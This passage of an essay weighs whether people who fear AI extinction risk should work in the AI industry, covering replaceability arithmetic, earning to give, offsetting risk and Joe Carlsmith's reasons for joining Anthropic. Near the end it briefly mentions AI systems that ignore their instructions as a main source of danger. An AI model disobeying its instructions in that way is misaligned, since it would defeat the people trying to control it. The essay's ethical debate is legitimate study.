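The figures that follow are invented to show how the method works. Suppose that 500,000 workers' labour for a year brings dangerous AI forward by one year, and that each year of delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If all of them contribute equally and nobody could replace them, one worker's yearly labour adds 0.01 ÷ 500,000, or 0.00000002, to the risk. With 8.2 billion people alive, that comes to about 164 expected deaths. If 90% of her work would get done anyway, about 16 remain, and at 99% there are fewer than two. The general formula is:

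expected deaths = (years of acceleration ÷ number of workers) × risk added per year × people alive × share of the work that would otherwise go undone

Only the population figure is reliable. The assumption that a year of delay cuts the risk by one percentage point is probably the weakest. For a worker who puts the whole risk at 10%, it implies that ten years of delay could remove the risk, which seems optimistic. If a year of delay cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, the 164 deaths would become 16. Some people think that slowing AI down could backfire, and if they are right, the figure is negative and staying at work saves lives.

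When people call themselves replaceable, they are arguing about the last factor in the formula, the share of their work that would go undone if they left. The harm is proportional to that share, so going from 98% to 99% replaceable halves it, while going from 10% to 20% reduces it by only a ninth. A worker who says she is 99% replaceable is therefore making a strong claim. If her employer has a 90% chance of filling her job with someone who would do it 90% as well, only 81% of the work gets done anyway, and 31 expected deaths remain.

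Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* points out that some companies hire every qualified person they can find, so nobody there replaces a worker who leaves. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd estimated that one more worker in an ordinary market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. By that estimate, between 20% and 80% of her work would be done without her, and the expected deaths lie between 33 and 131. Electricians may be more replaceable. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains that one more or one fewer job seeker may not change the number employed where unions hold wages above the market level or licences limit the number of jobs.

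The table varies one assumption at a time. The third row shows the case where 1,000 researchers account for a tenth of the year's acceleration, so each contributes fifty times as much to it as the average worker.

| Expected deaths from one year's work | Nobody would replace her | 90% done anyway | 99% done anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 164 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Equal share, but a year of delay cuts the risk by only 0.1 points | 16 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
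| One of 1,000 leading researchers | 8,200 | 820 | 82 |
| Equal share, counting future people as lives lost | about 20,000 | about 2,000 | about 200 |

Extinction would also prevent every later generation. The last row assumes that otherwise 100 million people would be born in each of the next 10,000 years, or a trillion in all. That is somewhat fewer births a year than now. Consequentialists disagree about whether preventing someone's birth is a loss comparable to a death, and those who think it isn't will use only the first row. Counting future people magnifies both the good a worker does by reducing the risk of extinction and the harm she does by raising it. It therefore doesn't settle whether leaving is better than staying to work on safety, though it does make her salary seem trivial compared with the effects of either choice.

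A consequentialist must also count what people would gain from having AI sooner. On these figures, accelerating AI by a year causes 82 million expected deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If safe AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, having it a year earlier would save about six million people, far fewer than the acceleration is expected to kill. But if a year of delay cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, acceleration would cause 8.2 million expected deaths, which is close to the number saved. Someone who cares only about people now alive, and thinks delay would reduce the risk only slightly, could reasonably conclude that acceleration does about as much good as harm. Counting future generations favours caution again, because an earlier cure gives people a few more decades of life, while extinction is permanent.

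### Whether an equal share is the right share

The estimate divides a total harm by the number of people who produce it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) calls this the Share-of-the-Total View and lists it first among five mistakes in moral mathematics. In one of his cases, flood water is rising around a hundred miners, and four people can raise them to safety by standing on a platform. Five people are available, one of whom could instead save ten others elsewhere. If all five go to the platform, each one's share is twenty lives, which seems better than saving ten. But four people would have been enough to save the miners, so the ten die needlessly.

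If only four rescuers are available to save a hundred miners, each rescuer's equal share is 25 lives. Suppose one of them could save fifty other people by leaving. The equal-share method implies that she should go, but then the hundred miners would die. Parfit concludes that each of the four should count as saving all hundred, with the help of the others, because all the miners would die if any one rescuer left.

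If a data centre site has electricians to spare, one departure changes nothing, even though the electrician who leaves had an equal share in the work. If only one person on the site is qualified to bring the high-voltage equipment into service, her departure could delay the whole building. An equal share is a reasonable first guess for a worker who knows nothing about her project, but most workers know something about how easily they could be replaced.

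They also know roughly what kind of work they do. According to the 2023 career guide from 80,000 Hours, scaling up (training larger models with more compute and data) probably does the most to bring dangerous AI closer. Building applications on finished models probably does much less. Because scaling depends on compute, infrastructure workers may together be responsible for a large part of the acceleration, even if most of them each contribute little. A leading researcher contributes far more than an equal share, but this barely reduces the electrician's share. If the thousand researchers in the table account for a tenth of the acceleration, the equal share of everyone else falls only from 164 expected deaths to 148.

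### Contributions too small to notice

If the shares are equal, a year of one worker's labour brings dangerous AI forward by about 63 seconds, which may seem too little to matter.

Glover argues against this view with a story. A hundred armed bandits enter a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. Afterwards they have moral doubts about what they did. They return a week later to find a hundred bowls of a hundred beans each, and this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go as hungry as before, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any villager. Glover derives a principle of divisibility from this case: where harm comes in degrees and a hundred acts together do noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm. Parfit argues similarly from a case in which a thousand people each add a pint of water to a cart for a thousand thirsty men. Shrader-Frechette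 (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers, but finds his three main arguments for it highly questionable.

Glover treats elections differently, because one vote either decides the result or does nothing. Extinction is similar. A minute's delay will almost certainly not affect whether humanity survives, but on the illustrative figures there is a one in fifty million chance that it will. Parfit thinks it is a mistake to ignore such small chances when the stakes are very high or when many people take the same chance. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large marginal state has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and argues that even this can justify voting. He also argues that if nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk, one of the many parts in many reactors would fairly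 soon cause a catastrophe. Likewise, if all 500,000 workers ignore their one in fifty million chance, together they ignore one percentage point of extinction risk.

A more practical difficulty is that data centres don't open a minute late. When an electrician leaves, the contractor either makes up the time with overtime or misses a deadline, which delays the opening by weeks. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argued that such jumps need not change the expected effect. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers who buy one chicken change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for another crate, so each purchase can be expected to add one chicken. Similarly, if every twentieth missing electrician delays a building by twenty days, each departure has a one in twenty chance of causing that delay, so its expected effect is one day, the same as the average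 delay per departure.

Mark Budolfson replied in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019) that real supply chains contain slack. Producers waste and store goods, so one purchase may be much less likely to have any effect than Kagan's arithmetic implies. Building sites have slack too, such as spare days in the schedule and electricians waiting for work. If this slack cuts the chance of causing the twenty-day delay from one in twenty to one in 2,000, the expected delay falls from one day to about fourteen minutes.

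The average is a fair estimate if the worker has no idea how close her project is to missing a deadline, but it is too high if she knows that the crew is two weeks ahead. The crew can use up that lead, however. In its discussion of labour economics, 80,000 Hours notes that a firm may ignore most small changes in its workforce and still respond to one, because earlier changes have brought it to the point of responding. A developer that is waiting for a building to open probably has little time to spare.

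### Colleagues who reason alike

Parfit accepts the basic idea behind replaceability. He thinks that if someone else is certain to save one person's life, and only you can save another person's arm, you should save the arm. But he calls it a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither makes a difference, given what the other does, yet it would be absurd to say neither does wrong. Parfit says an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

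So if ten cluster engineers keep a training run going when nine would be enough, all ten may be acting wrongly. This applies less clearly to an engineer who is merely replaceable, because X and Y both fire, whereas the applicant who would take her job has done nothing yet. Parfit's other principle may apply to her more easily. He holds that someone who has done the best she could alone may still have failed to do what she ought, if she belonged to a group that could have done better and she could have persuaded it to. By this principle, an engineer whose teammates share her fears should ask what they could do together.

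Other engineers may make the same choice she does, even if she doesn't persuade them. Suppose 1,000 cluster engineers share her beliefs, have similar savings and are thinking about the same argument. If she concludes that she may stay because she is replaceable, most of them will probably conclude the same, and many will probably leave if she does. An employer that can replace 99% of one engineer's work may be able to replace only half the work of a thousand. In that case, on the illustrative figures, their combined yearly labour accounts for 82,000 expected deaths, or 82 per engineer, compared with the 1.6 she calculated when she considered only herself.

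Philosophers disagree about whether she may count the choices of colleagues she doesn't influence. Evidential decision theorists think she may, because her own choice is evidence of what people like her will do, and she should choose the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theorists reply that the others will stay or leave whatever she does, so she should count only what her own choice brings about. If she does count her colleagues' choices, she must count all the consequences of their leaving, including that if every frightened engineer resigned, only those who aren't worried would remain.

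When the worker considers the thousand engineers, she is predicting what real people will do, and she could be wrong about how closely they resemble her. This differs from asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover reports David Lyons's argument that a utilitarian gains nothing from asking that question once she describes her act fully. She would have to ask what would happen if everyone took such a job *when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it*, and the answer is again that nothing would change.

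A worker can also influence people directly. Glover notes that a scientist who refuses weapons work on principle may slightly lower its standing among colleagues and can then campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such effects can build on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. But Glover concedes that the effects may be very small if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and can't find another job.

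Spreading the replaceability argument may itself do harm, because people who hear it may use it to excuse almost anything. According to a lecture summary from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover's essay suggests a possible remedy, which is to keep the idea secret from all but a few people. Todd made a similar point in 80,000 Hours' apology, writing that it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability.

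### Who would have to leave

Even the smaller figures are large by ordinary standards. An electrician who learned that her job would kill two people a year would not weigh those deaths against her overtime pay, and a consequentialist who gives everyone's life equal weight could not do so either. If the illustrative figures were right for every worker, each of them would have to leave unless she could prevent more deaths by staying, for example by donating part of her pay. This view implies no general duty to leave because the figures differ so much from job to job, and may even be negative for some workers.

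If dozens of other electricians are waiting for work and the site is ahead of schedule, a union electrician probably changes nothing by leaving. If she would also have to take her children out of school to find another job, a consequentialist would tell her to stay. But she might have a duty to leave a site that couldn't replace her, if the delay would make people safer.

The chip designer's job can be harder to justify here than in the table on complicity, because her distance from the training run no longer counts in her favour. A consequentialist asks how much later the next generation of chips would arrive without her, or how much slower they would be. Most designers on a large team may make almost no difference, but one whose ideas make every developer's processors faster could make more difference than any single cluster engineer.

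The table gives 820 expected deaths a year for a leading researcher, even if 90% of her work would get done without her. If she believes those figures, she has a very strong duty to stop this work, and doing it for a rival developer instead would not fulfil that duty. But if she has good reason to think that her work makes extinction less likely, the same reasoning may require her to stay.

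## Staying in order to donate

Suppose the cluster engineer earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to charities that prevent malaria. If she is right about AI, her job does some harm, but her donations also keep children alive. This is an example of earning to give, which means taking or keeping a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay.

MacAskill argues for taking a lucrative job in order to donate, using the example of Sophie, the graduate in his paper on replaceability. She could earn $50,000 a year as a doctor for a charity in a poor country, or $150,000 in a lucrative job. If she takes the lucrative job and donates two-thirds of her pay, she lives on the same income and funds two charity workers instead of being one. She can also choose which health programmes to fund, while a doctor seldom gets to choose between them. MacAskill cites a finding that the best programmes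 in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. If better evidence emerges in ten years, Sophie can redirect her donations at once, while retraining would take years. Whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably donate little, so nearly everything she gives is extra.

These advantages multiply. MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could fund two charity workers, that she could choose charities ten times as effective as the one that would have employed her, and that half the good she would do in a charity job would happen without her. On these guesses, donating does 2 × 10 × 2, or 40, times as much good as doing the charity work herself.

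The figure of 40 assumes a harmless job. Harmful jobs can pay even more because fewer people want them, and MacAskill thinks it is often better to take a harmful job and donate more than to take a harmless job and donate less.

### Whether donations can excuse harm

Almost everyone thinks it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even though four more people survive. Someone who endangers strangers through her work and saves other strangers by donating her salary may seem to be doing the same thing.

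MacAskill again appeals to replaceability in reply. He compares the worker to Jim, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, who would otherwise die with them. Williams used the story in an attack on utilitarianism, but even he thought Jim should probably shoot.

If the worker adds some harm of her own, MacAskill points out that she doesn't intend it. Many people think a pilot in a war may bomb a munitions factory even though some civilians nearby will die, but may not aim at the civilians. The good must still be much greater than the harm. MacAskill agrees that the pilot shouldn't kill 100 civilians to save 101.

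MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the earnings to save 1,200 Jews. Anyone who thinks that working for an evil organisation is always wrong has to explain why people admire him. But Schindler differs from a donor at an AI company in ways that weaken MacAskill's argument. He deliberately ran his factories badly, whereas a researcher receives her salary and shares for making models more capable and would soon lose her job if she deliberately worked badly. Unlike Schindler, she can also move to a harmless company and keep donating.

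### Lives saved and lives endangered

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2024 that a $3,000 donation can save a life in Nigeria by paying for preventive malaria medicine (*How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?*). The groups it recommends save a life for $3,500 to $5,500, according to a press article on 1001rss. Coefficient Giving, a funder, believes that the more than $1 billion it had already committed to GiveWell's recommendations has saved over 100,000 lives, or roughly one per $10,000 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025).

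Donors are partly replaceable too. *How Much Money Saves A Life?* explains that a charity handing out vitamin A in a district may only free another charity to spend its money on something less useful. GiveWell tries to correct its figures for this.

At $5,000 per life, the engineer's $50,000 saves ten people a year, fewer than the 16 expected deaths in the illustrative estimate if 90% of her work would get done without her. The break-even point is about 94%, above which her donations save more people than her work is expected to kill. It falls to 90% if saving a life costs $3,000 and rises to 97% if it costs $10,000.

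This overstates the benefit of staying because it counts the whole donation as a result of her job. If she could still give $35,000 a year after moving to a bank, staying would add only $15,000, or three lives. She would then have to be 98% replaceable.

An electrician can donate less. Jimmy Herrera, an apprentice who works 60 hours a week at $43 an hour, would make about $150,000 a year if his overtime pays time and a half. An electrician on the same wages who gave away a tenth would donate about $15,000. On an ordinary 40-hour site she would make $86,000 and donate $8,600, so the data centre job adds about $6,400 a year to her donations, which could save a little more than one life.

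A leading researcher can give far more. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 Anthropic let employees who had worked there for at least two years sell up to $2 million of their shares back to the company. If she could donate that much every year, and could donate nothing from any other job, she would save 400 people a year by staying.

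| Worker | Extra donation from staying | Lives saved a year | Expected deaths a year if nobody replaced her | Share of her work that must get done anyway for the two to balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician giving a tenth of her wages | $6,400 | 1.3 | 164 | 99.2% |
| Cluster engineer who could give $35,000 from another job | $15,000 | 3 | 164 | 98.2% |
| Cluster engineer who would otherwise give nothing | $50,000 | 10 | 164 | 93.9% |
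| Leading researcher | $2 million | 400 | 8,200 | 95.1% |

The researcher's pay is evidence that she would fail the test, because employers don't usually offer millions to keep someone whose work they could get done almost as well without her. This is so even though her pay rises with her contribution, which seems to make the test easier for her than for the electrician. The electrician may well be more than 99% replaceable. If so, her donation does a little more good than her work does harm, which gives her a good reason to donate but only a weak reason to choose the data centre job.

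If delaying AI by a year would cut the risk of extinction by only a tenth of a percentage point, the engineer who donates $50,000 saves more lives by staying than by leaving, provided that more than 39% of her work would get done without her. But if she also counts the future people who would never be born after an extinction, the ten lives her donation saves from malaria are negligible by comparison.

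### How large the benefit must be

MacAskill's paper is more permissive than the advice he later helped to write for his own organisation. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* recommends against any career that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good, and some of its reasons are meant for consequentialists. A harmful job can damage the worker's character and the reputation of the causes she supports. It may also encourage other people to take similar jobs without donating anything. She has probably overestimated the benefits, because the plan that looks best is often the one whose benefits she has overestimated most, and she should be especially suspicious if it also makes her rich. She can also usually find a similar job that is harmless and nearly as good.

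The exceptions depend on how far the good exceeds the harm. 80,000 Hours suggests, from a rough impression of the philosophical literature, that harming people may become permissible when the benefits are about 100 times as large as the harm. People with consequentialist leanings might accept 10 times, and strict deontologists might demand more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough. It also matters whether the people harmed agreed to it and whether anyone is being exploited.

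The article applies this rule to a financier who, like the engineer, earns $200,000 and donates $50,000. It estimates that such a job does $42,000 to $70,000 of economic damage a year. The donation does as much good as giving $4 million to random Americans, more than 50 times the damage. Even that doesn't clearly justify the job, so the financier must still check that he isn't deceiving or exploiting anyone.

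The engineer's position is much worse, because the expected harm from her job is deaths rather than lost money. Even if 99% of her work would get done without her, the ten lives she saves by donating are only about six times the 1.6 deaths she can expect to cause. That ratio might be enough if the deaths were a side effect, but the people she endangers never consented, and 80,000 Hours treats missing consent as a reason to turn a job down. For the ratio to reach 100, 99.94% of her work would have to get done without her. By this rule, donations to prevent malaria can almost never justify a job that the worker believes has a serious chance of helping to kill everyone.

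### Offsetting the risk itself

The engineer could instead give her $50,000 to people who work on making AI safe. She would then be trying to reduce the danger she adds to, like a traveller who buys carbon offsets. MacAskill says in a footnote that he thinks people find it acceptable to emit carbon dioxide if they offset it fully, because then nobody is worse off, and some people are better off if the emitters offset more than they emit.

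Extinction risk, like carbon dioxide, endangers everyone. If an engineer donates to prevent malaria, she may save a child, but the donation does nothing for the neighbour whose life her work puts at risk. If she instead donates to reduce extinction risk, and lowers it by more than her work raises it, the neighbour is safer too. A contractualist would struggle to identify anyone who could object. Counting future generations tips the comparison between her work and her donation when she gives to malaria charities, but not when she gives to reduce extinction risk.

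On the illustrative figures, an engineer adds 0.000000002 to the risk each year if 90% of her work would be done without her. Her $50,000 donation cancels this if a billion dollars spent on AI safety lowers the risk by 0.004 percentage points. If a billion dollars lowers it by 0.1 points, she removes 25 times as much risk as she adds.

Nobody knows how large a donation would offset the extinction risk that an engineer's work adds. An airline passenger buying carbon offsets can ask how many tonnes of carbon a forest holds, but no instrument measures extinction risk. Some of the safety research that donations fund may also help developers build and sell more capable models sooner. Because of this uncertainty, an engineer who wants a reason to keep her salary will find it easy to believe an estimate that favours staying.

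A deontologist may object to the engineer staying even if her donations offset the risk her work adds. Suppose a man drives home drunk after paying for taxis for two other drunk drivers. The streets are safer than if all three had driven, but he should have taken a taxi too. The engineer is in the same position if she could leave and keep donating. If she could fund the safety work only by staying, the comparison fails, and a deontologist must decide whether she may add a small risk to everyone's life to remove a larger one.

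### What AI company staff give

Anthropic's staff are the best-documented case of donations on this scale. The company listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. About half of the employees pledge shares under a company matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company matches pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimates that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company could add about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

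If a long-serving researcher pledges shares worth $50,000, the three-to-one match means charities receive $200,000, enough to save 40 lives at $5,000 each. An electrician or a cluster engineer at another company would need a similar scheme from her own employer to multiply her donations in this way.

Many of the people giving this money have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where money does the most good. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to groups linked to that movement and to AI safety research. Global health charities can probably use a great deal of money too. GiveWell directed $427 million to its chosen programmes in 2025, expects to direct about $1 billion in 2026, and is preparing for several times that amount.

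Public estimates of how much money AI safety groups could use well are hard to find. A malaria charity can buy more medicine, but a research group mostly has to hire people. If employing one researcher cost $300,000 a year, $23 billion would pay for more than 7,600 researchers for ten years, and few people know how to do this work. KSL quotes Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects: "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

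MacAskill's argument about Sophie reverses if money becomes plentiful while skilled people stay scarce. An AI safety group with several rich supporters could easily replace the engineer's $50,000, but it might take a year to find someone with her skills. 80,000 Hours has already judged that talent is scarcer than money in many fields.

### Donors who hold shares

A donor who holds her employer's shares can give more if the company grows faster, but faster growth may be what she fears. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, and at about 24 times that when it listed. If an employee published a warning that halved the share price, she would halve her own donation. Most staff can't escape this conflict quickly, because they cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

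Donating the shares doesn't end the conflict if the recipient keeps them. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, KSL reports. The nonprofit now gains if Anthropic grows. A cluster engineer who donates cash from her monthly salary largely avoids the problem.

She is also more likely to carry out her plan. MacAskill worries that people who earn to give may adopt their rich colleagues' values and keep the money, so he suggests that they announce their intentions publicly or bind themselves by a legal deed. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the pledges of Anthropic's founders are voluntary and can be withdrawn, and that the company's shares had fallen below the listing price within a week. A worker who expects catastrophe within ten years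 has a particular reason not to wait, since her work adds to the danger now and a donation in 2035 may come too late.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his shares vested, which forfeited them, but he kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford in November 2026, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why. NDTV reported that Coxon answered "I like money, bro" and agreed that it was "blood money". He conceded that giving up the shares would let him take the moral high ground, and said he would donate the proceeds if he thought that would change anything. When Reich pressed him about his credibility, Coxon replied that Reich could also stop asking, then agreed with Reich that this was a dodge.

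Coxon has not disclosed what the shares are worth, and he may be right that selling them would do nothing about AI. But every $5,000 from the sale could probably save a life, so it is hard to accept that a donation would change nothing. He had never promised to donate, but he found it harder to part with money he already had than to give up his career and his Anthropic shares over the danger. Someone who justifies staying by what she will give away later should expect to find it hard too.

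The recipients may also become dependent on donors who hold AI shares. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes how Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round and also pays for research into whether AI could threaten humanity. A safety group whose donors all hold AI shares may hesitate to call for a halt that would make those shares worthless. Having many such donors doesn't protect the group, because one fall in the market would hurt them all. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and has ruled out spending that money on lobbying or political donations. This protects the fund from charges of buying influence, but groups lobbying for limits on AI will have to find other donors. Some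 of them might have more use for $6,400 in cash from an electrician than a well-funded research institute would.

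## Staying in order to reduce the danger from inside

Some workers would rather make AI safer themselves than donate money for others to do it, and they think the best place to do this is inside a company that builds the AI they fear. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic for this reason in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. He helps write the document that sets out the character and values Anthropic's Claude models should have.

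Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic even though he accepts most of Häggström's case against the developers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing, or helping to cause, human extinction or a complete loss of human power, and that everyone who takes a job there should face this. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He doesn't think cures and economic growth justify it, and he thinks a company can defend building superintelligence only by arguing that someone else would build it anyway. He supports worldwide limits that would stop everyone from building it until people understand far better how to do so safely.

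### Why he joined

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. A company with the most capable models can study their alarming behaviour and publish what it finds. It can also set standards that other developers copy and argue for regulation. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He sees weaknesses in this comparison, because without the company its staff might be doing something useful elsewhere. He also distrusts any hopeful story in which Anthropic does the right thing even though it cripples its business.

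The evidence since then is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Dario Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had delayed its Mythos model and refuses to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed to $500 billion of compute deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new safety policy that drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show the risk is under control. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps Amodei listed cost Anthropic a good deal. But the company could afford them, so they don't remove Carlsmith's doubt about what it would do if the right choice threatened its survival.

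Even if Anthropic made the world more dangerous overall, Carlsmith doesn't think that would settle whether he should work there. He thinks the main consequentialist reason to avoid a harmful company is that employees normally add to whatever it is doing. But an employee's work can also reduce the danger. Suppose a developer raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 11%, and one of its safety researchers lowers it to 10.99%. Her work there makes everyone slightly safer, even though the company still wrongs them.

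He concedes that such a job could be impermissible even if its results are good. His intuition that it is sometimes permissible is based on people he knows who work on safety inside AI companies, including Evan Hubinger. Contractualists can support this intuition, because the people the company endangers have strong objections to the company but hardly any to a principle that lets someone join it and lower their risk. Kutz's account of complicity sets aside the difference an employee makes, so much depends on whether she is helping to build the model or restraining the people who build it. A safety researcher whose methods go into every release is probably doing some of both.

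The staff of every developer can use this reasoning, so it may seem to keep the race going. If all of them would be safer if everyone stopped, perhaps Anthropic should act as it wants the others to act, and shut down. Carlsmith answers that some developers intend to carry on whatever anyone else does, so they would not follow Anthropic's example. Holden Karnofsky, who also went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, takes a similar view in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, where he denies that everyone in the industry wishes they could slow down and feels forced to race. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a personal as well as a professional interest in the question. Marks, who does safety research at Anthropic, writes that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". Both men could be right if the staff want to slow down more than the people who run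 the companies do.

Carlsmith's particular job might not reduce the risk much because, as he acknowledges, most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and better instructions would do little to prevent that. Writing a rule against taking over the world is easy, but building a model that obeys it is hard. He gives this objection some weight, but he thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly chosen instructions, as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Much of a model's behaviour may also fall between obedience and disobedience, where the wording could matter in ways nobody has foreseen. Amanda Askell, the document's main author, gave a simpler reason for the work in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*. She said that people teach one another to be good, and that skipping that step with AI models "seems kind of crazy".

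### What would make him leave

Carlsmith thinks that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere. He would also consider leaving if he could no longer write as much or as freely as he wants, which he sees as a strong reason to go. Before he joined, Anthropic agreed that he needs its approval only for writing about his own work there. He has since published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in his own name, so the agreement seems to have held for at least one awkward subject. He also plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably resign even if Anthropic's shares lost value.

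He says there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, but he doesn't say how to tell when it has come, or what level of danger would make him resign. Someone who follows his example would do well to write down their own threshold for resigning before they start, since people's views tend to drift towards those of their colleagues.

One reader commented that the essay reads like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith overlooked the option of working against the company, perhaps as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Carlsmith partly answers this in the essay. He argues that restraint mostly provides time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe. He also thinks people inside a developer can help bring about restraint, for example by getting the company to support regulation or share evidence of danger. It is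 harder to say whether he would achieve more as a diplomat, and he doesn't claim to know.

### Jobs that reduce the risk and jobs that speed AI up

Carlsmith's argument applies to people whose own work makes AI safer, but most jobs at a frontier developer do not involve such work. In its career guide, 80,000 Hours identifies a small group of jobs aimed directly at reducing the risk, including safety research, some work on regulation, writing and applying the rules for releasing models, and protecting the company's systems from theft. This work can do good even if the company as a whole makes things worse, and the people who do it have access to stronger models and more compute than outsiders do.

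The vast majority of jobs mainly help the company succeed and bring dangerous AI closer. These include training larger models, sales, fundraising and personnel. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders and structure enough to "feel awesome" about it being a force for good.

This advice dates from June 2023, with a substantial update in August 2024, and some of the evidence behind it is out of date. 80,000 Hours praised Anthropic's 2023 safety policy as an example that OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have followed. Anthropic has since dropped the policy's commitment to stop unilaterally, so a worker who trusted the company because of that policy now has to reassess it.

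By this division, Coxon and Hubinger may both have chosen well, since Coxon trained models for companies he didn't trust and Hubinger leads safety research. But according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*, Coxon, who had joined Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety, came to believe that even earnest safety work can't make it responsible to develop human-level AI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Carlsmith could agree and still want somebody to do the safety work until a slowdown comes.

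Some people take a job that speeds AI up to learn skills they plan to use later to make it safer. The eleven experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, who wrote no later than spring 2023, disagree about this. One thinks the good that comes from what a junior researcher learns probably outweighs the harm from her work. Another thinks the harm of hastening AI far outweighs such benefits, and that each conscientious person who takes the job weakens the example of those who refuse it. The first expert also says that staff can often shift their work towards safety projects. A researcher who trains models should therefore ask for a transfer before assuming she has to resign.

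### The case against safety work at AI companies

Some critics think even jobs meant to reduce the risk do harm, because safety techniques also improve products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training then steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Many researchers consider this a way to make models do what people want, but it also gave companies chatbots they could sell. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models generally help engineers build more useful ones. One of 80,000 Hours' experts, who is otherwise supportive of working at AI companies, warns that a real gain in safety can backfire by hiding signs of a later problem or by encouraging a company to release a model it would have held back.

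If bringing dangerous AI forward by a year adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, as in the earlier estimate, a safety technique that brings it forward by a week adds about 0.02 points. If the total risk is 10%, the technique has to remove one five-hundredth of that risk to offset the increase. A technique that brought dangerous AI forward by a year would have to remove a tenth of the risk.

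The critics' case is therefore strongest if safety research at these companies does almost nothing to prevent extinction, and many critics believe this. They think the research makes current models behave better, which gives companies an excuse to continue, but brings no one closer to controlling AI that is cleverer than people.

Researchers at these companies concede much of this. Marks writes that present methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. He says the plan, so far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Carlsmith describes the plan as either getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem, and calls it nowhere near good enough. But if people are going to rely on AI systems to do this research, the trustworthiness of those systems matters a great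 deal, and present safety work may affect it. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces the risk on balance, though it admits experts disagree about which research does.

Ellen (2025) argues in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* that nothing Anthropic has done for safety could make up for the time the world lost because of those researchers. In his account, they rapidly scaled up GPT models at OpenAI and then founded a competitor. Even if he is right, a worker deciding whether to join Anthropic now can't restore that time by staying away, so she has to ask what her own work would add.

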